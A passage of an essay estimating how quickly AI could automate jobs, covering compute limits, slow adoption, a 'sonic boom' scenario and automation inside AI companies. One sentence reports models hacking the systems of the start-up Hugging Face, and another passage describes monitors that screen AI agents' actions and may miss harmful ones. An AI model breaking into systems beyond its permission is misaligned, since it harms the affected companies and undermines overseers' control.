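Computing power is another reason for his caution. He expects AI to need, initially, at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ calculations a second, equivalent to four million people at 10¹⁵ per brain. If chips keep improving at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computation of all human brains in 20 years' time. But that annual spending would be about a hundred times what buyers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024.

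AI could therefore become capable of doing any single remote job years before there were enough chips to do all of them, as Davidson also pointed out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* likewise distinguishes between AI taking over the remote research at most individual companies and AI doing so at all of them at once. Neither better software nor more willing managers would remove that delay.

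Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton also expect decades, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but mainly because adoption is slow. They separate inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change. They expect the greatest caution where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to insist on their own trials.

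Physical work could also slow adoption. Epoch AI had a language model sort the tasks in the US occupational database and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. But the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations. In the rest, an AI that could do every remote task would still leave at least one of those five tasks to a person, and the employer would have to divide up the job before saving a salary.

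The pandemic is evidence that firms can reorganise much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, and economic output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch AI thinks much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. But switching to remote work was easier than replacing workers with AI, because firms kept the same employees, who already knew the job and had the firm's trust. Firms were also forced to switch because offices had closed. A competitor that halved its costs might put similar pressure on a firm, but probably over years.

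### Could AI's use jump suddenly?

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI's economic value might jump suddenly, in what he called a "sonic boom". Fitting today's models into a firm's workflows takes a great deal of tedious work, and a drop-in AI remote worker would require much less. If AI companies build one before firms have finished integrating the older models, firms will go straight from using AI a little to using it a great deal.

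Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm needs three years to integrate a model that is available now. A drop-in model comes out in two years and takes six months to install. The firm would have the drop-in model at work after 2.5 years, six months before it finished integrating the older one. More generally, the jump happens if

years until the drop-in model arrives + years to install it < years to integrate today's model

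Changing any of the three numbers can remove it:

| Integrating today's model | Drop-in model arrives after | Installing it takes | What the firm uses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 6 months | The drop-in model, after 2.5 years |
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 6 months | Both are ready after 3 years |
| 3 years | 4 years | 6 months | Today's model, for a year and a half |
| 1.5 years | 2 years | 6 months | Today's model, for a year |
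| 3 years | 2 years | 18 months | Today's model, for six months |

Across the economy, the size of the jump depends on how much firms differ in how long they take to adopt AI. If ten firms need 1, 1.5, 2 and so on up to 5.5 years to integrate today's model, three of them are using AI just before the drop-in model is ready at 2.5 years, and all ten are using AI once it is ready. But if the drop-in model took some firms six months to install and others five years, the remaining seven would adopt AI one by one over several years, without a noticeable boom.

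Six months is the most doubtful number in the example. A drop-in model removes most of the adaptation, but an owner still has to decide whether to trust it with the bank account. At the hospital, an agent that needed no adaptation would still need 23 months of reviews, trials and live use. If it came out in two years, it would be in use almost four years from now, while today's agent would be in use after two. The hospital could probably save some time by reusing the records it had tidied and the approvals it had worked out for the older agent.

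Expectations could make the jump larger. A manager who believes that a drop-in model will arrive in two years has little reason to start a three-year integration now. If many managers think this way, firms will use less AI in the meantime and more of them will switch at once. They will have wasted two years if the drop-in model is late.

### Inside the AI companies

The gap ought to be shortest at AI companies, because they own the models, their engineers already work with agents, and tests can check much of what the agents produce.

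Anthropic has put AI to use quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a measure the company published in September, which rates its AI research and development as a whole on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No area measured had reached AL5.

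OpenAI's figures are less favorable. It reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This counts only successes, so agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. The two companies' figures are compatible because a person also supervises the work that Claude leads.

Both companies reported these numbers about themselves. Anthropic's estimate draws on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that this kind of evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,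 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose supplementing benchmark scores with other measures, such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital.

More code has not brought a matching increase in research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If coding had become eight times as fast and nothing else had changed, research would be less than twice as fast if coding had originally taken up less than about 57% of the research time. This is only a rough check, because an eightfold increase in code isn't the same as an eightfold increase in speed.

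Checking is one thing that slows the rest down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, and Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change as well. Choosing what to work on is another. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes this "research taste" as the main ability that still keeps people involved. This is a limitation of the model, so faster adoption can't fix it.

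Kokotajlo's one-day forecast remains untested because it starts when AI can do 99% of the research. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% took six months. Better models and greater willingness to use them probably both contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects. The rise fits his view that AI companies will adopt AI much faster than a hospital would.

Permission can also be quick inside such a company. Mint reports that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before it happened, usually within seconds. It blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. This takes far less time than having a person approve each step, but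 nobody outside the company can tell how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

Kokotajlo's exception for deliberate slowdowns has turned out to matter. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of the start-up Hugging Face, and that the heads of both companies have urged the industry to slow down. Even an employer that owns a model and wants to use it may have to wait until the employer can control the model.

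### Can AI do its own adaptation?

Kokotajlo expected AI to take over much of the practical work that Cotra worried about. AI can already do some of this work. For example, Yu and colleagues had a strong model redesign a small model's harness.

AI adapts best when a test can show whether a change worked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that complete very large software projects by testing their work, finding mistakes and trying again. The agents make poor decisions along the way, but they usually discover them in the next round of tests. Connecting an agent to a hospital's billing system is largely this kind of work, because a test can check whether each payment appears against the right bill.

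Finding out how the hospital really works is harder. An agent might not discover that one insurer always pays in two instalments, or that the finance director wants to hear about large refunds before anyone sends them. No test would fail if it missed such a rule. The agent could read old correspondence and question the staff, but the staff would have to make time to answer.

An AI that could do all of its own adaptation would be drop-in capable, but the job would not yet be automated in use. The AI might take a month to connect itself to the hospital's systems, prepare the paperwork for the legal review and run the trial on old accounts. The hospital would still need eight months of live use, while it redesigned its procedures, and then six months to move the accountant, so the total would fall from 24 months to 15.

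AI could also shorten the period of live use, for example by checking every entry instead of a sample. But it can't make a year's worth of unusual bills arrive in a week, and the hospital would lose an important safeguard by letting the agent approve its own access.

### Three jobs compared

The estimates below are rough judgements of how long automating each job would take after AI systems became able to do it in full.

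| Job | Adaptation | Permission | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company | Days | Weeks or months | Weeks |
| Hospital accountant | Months at the first hospital, less at later ones | A year or more | Several months to two years |
| University mathematician | Little for proofs, more for teaching and supervision | Little for proofs, more for marking and students' records | One or more decades |

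For the *AI engineer*, permission will probably take longest. Developers already train and test their models on this work, and competition gives them a strong reason to use the results. But engineers at these companies have access to valuable models and enormous computing power, so an agent with the same access could do a lot of damage. One serious incident could add weeks or months to the delay.

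For the *hospital accountant*, permission is also the main cause of delay, but for different reasons. The agent would handle patients' records and other people's money, and the hospital would have to satisfy its auditors. In the invented schedule, the trial and live use take 12 of the 24 months. A vendor that had already served a hundred hospitals could cut the adaptation to a few weeks. Its record elsewhere might also shorten the trial, though the sepsis program shows why a hospital shouldn't skip it.

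Adoption takes by far the longest for the *university mathematician*. Many professors hold permanent posts, and universities usually shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. If professors stay for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, about one in thirty retires each year. A department that never hired again would take 15 years to lose half its mathematicians, even if an AI could do all their work from the start. A university could close the whole department within a year or two, but it would then have to trust the AI to teach calculus to engineering students straight away.
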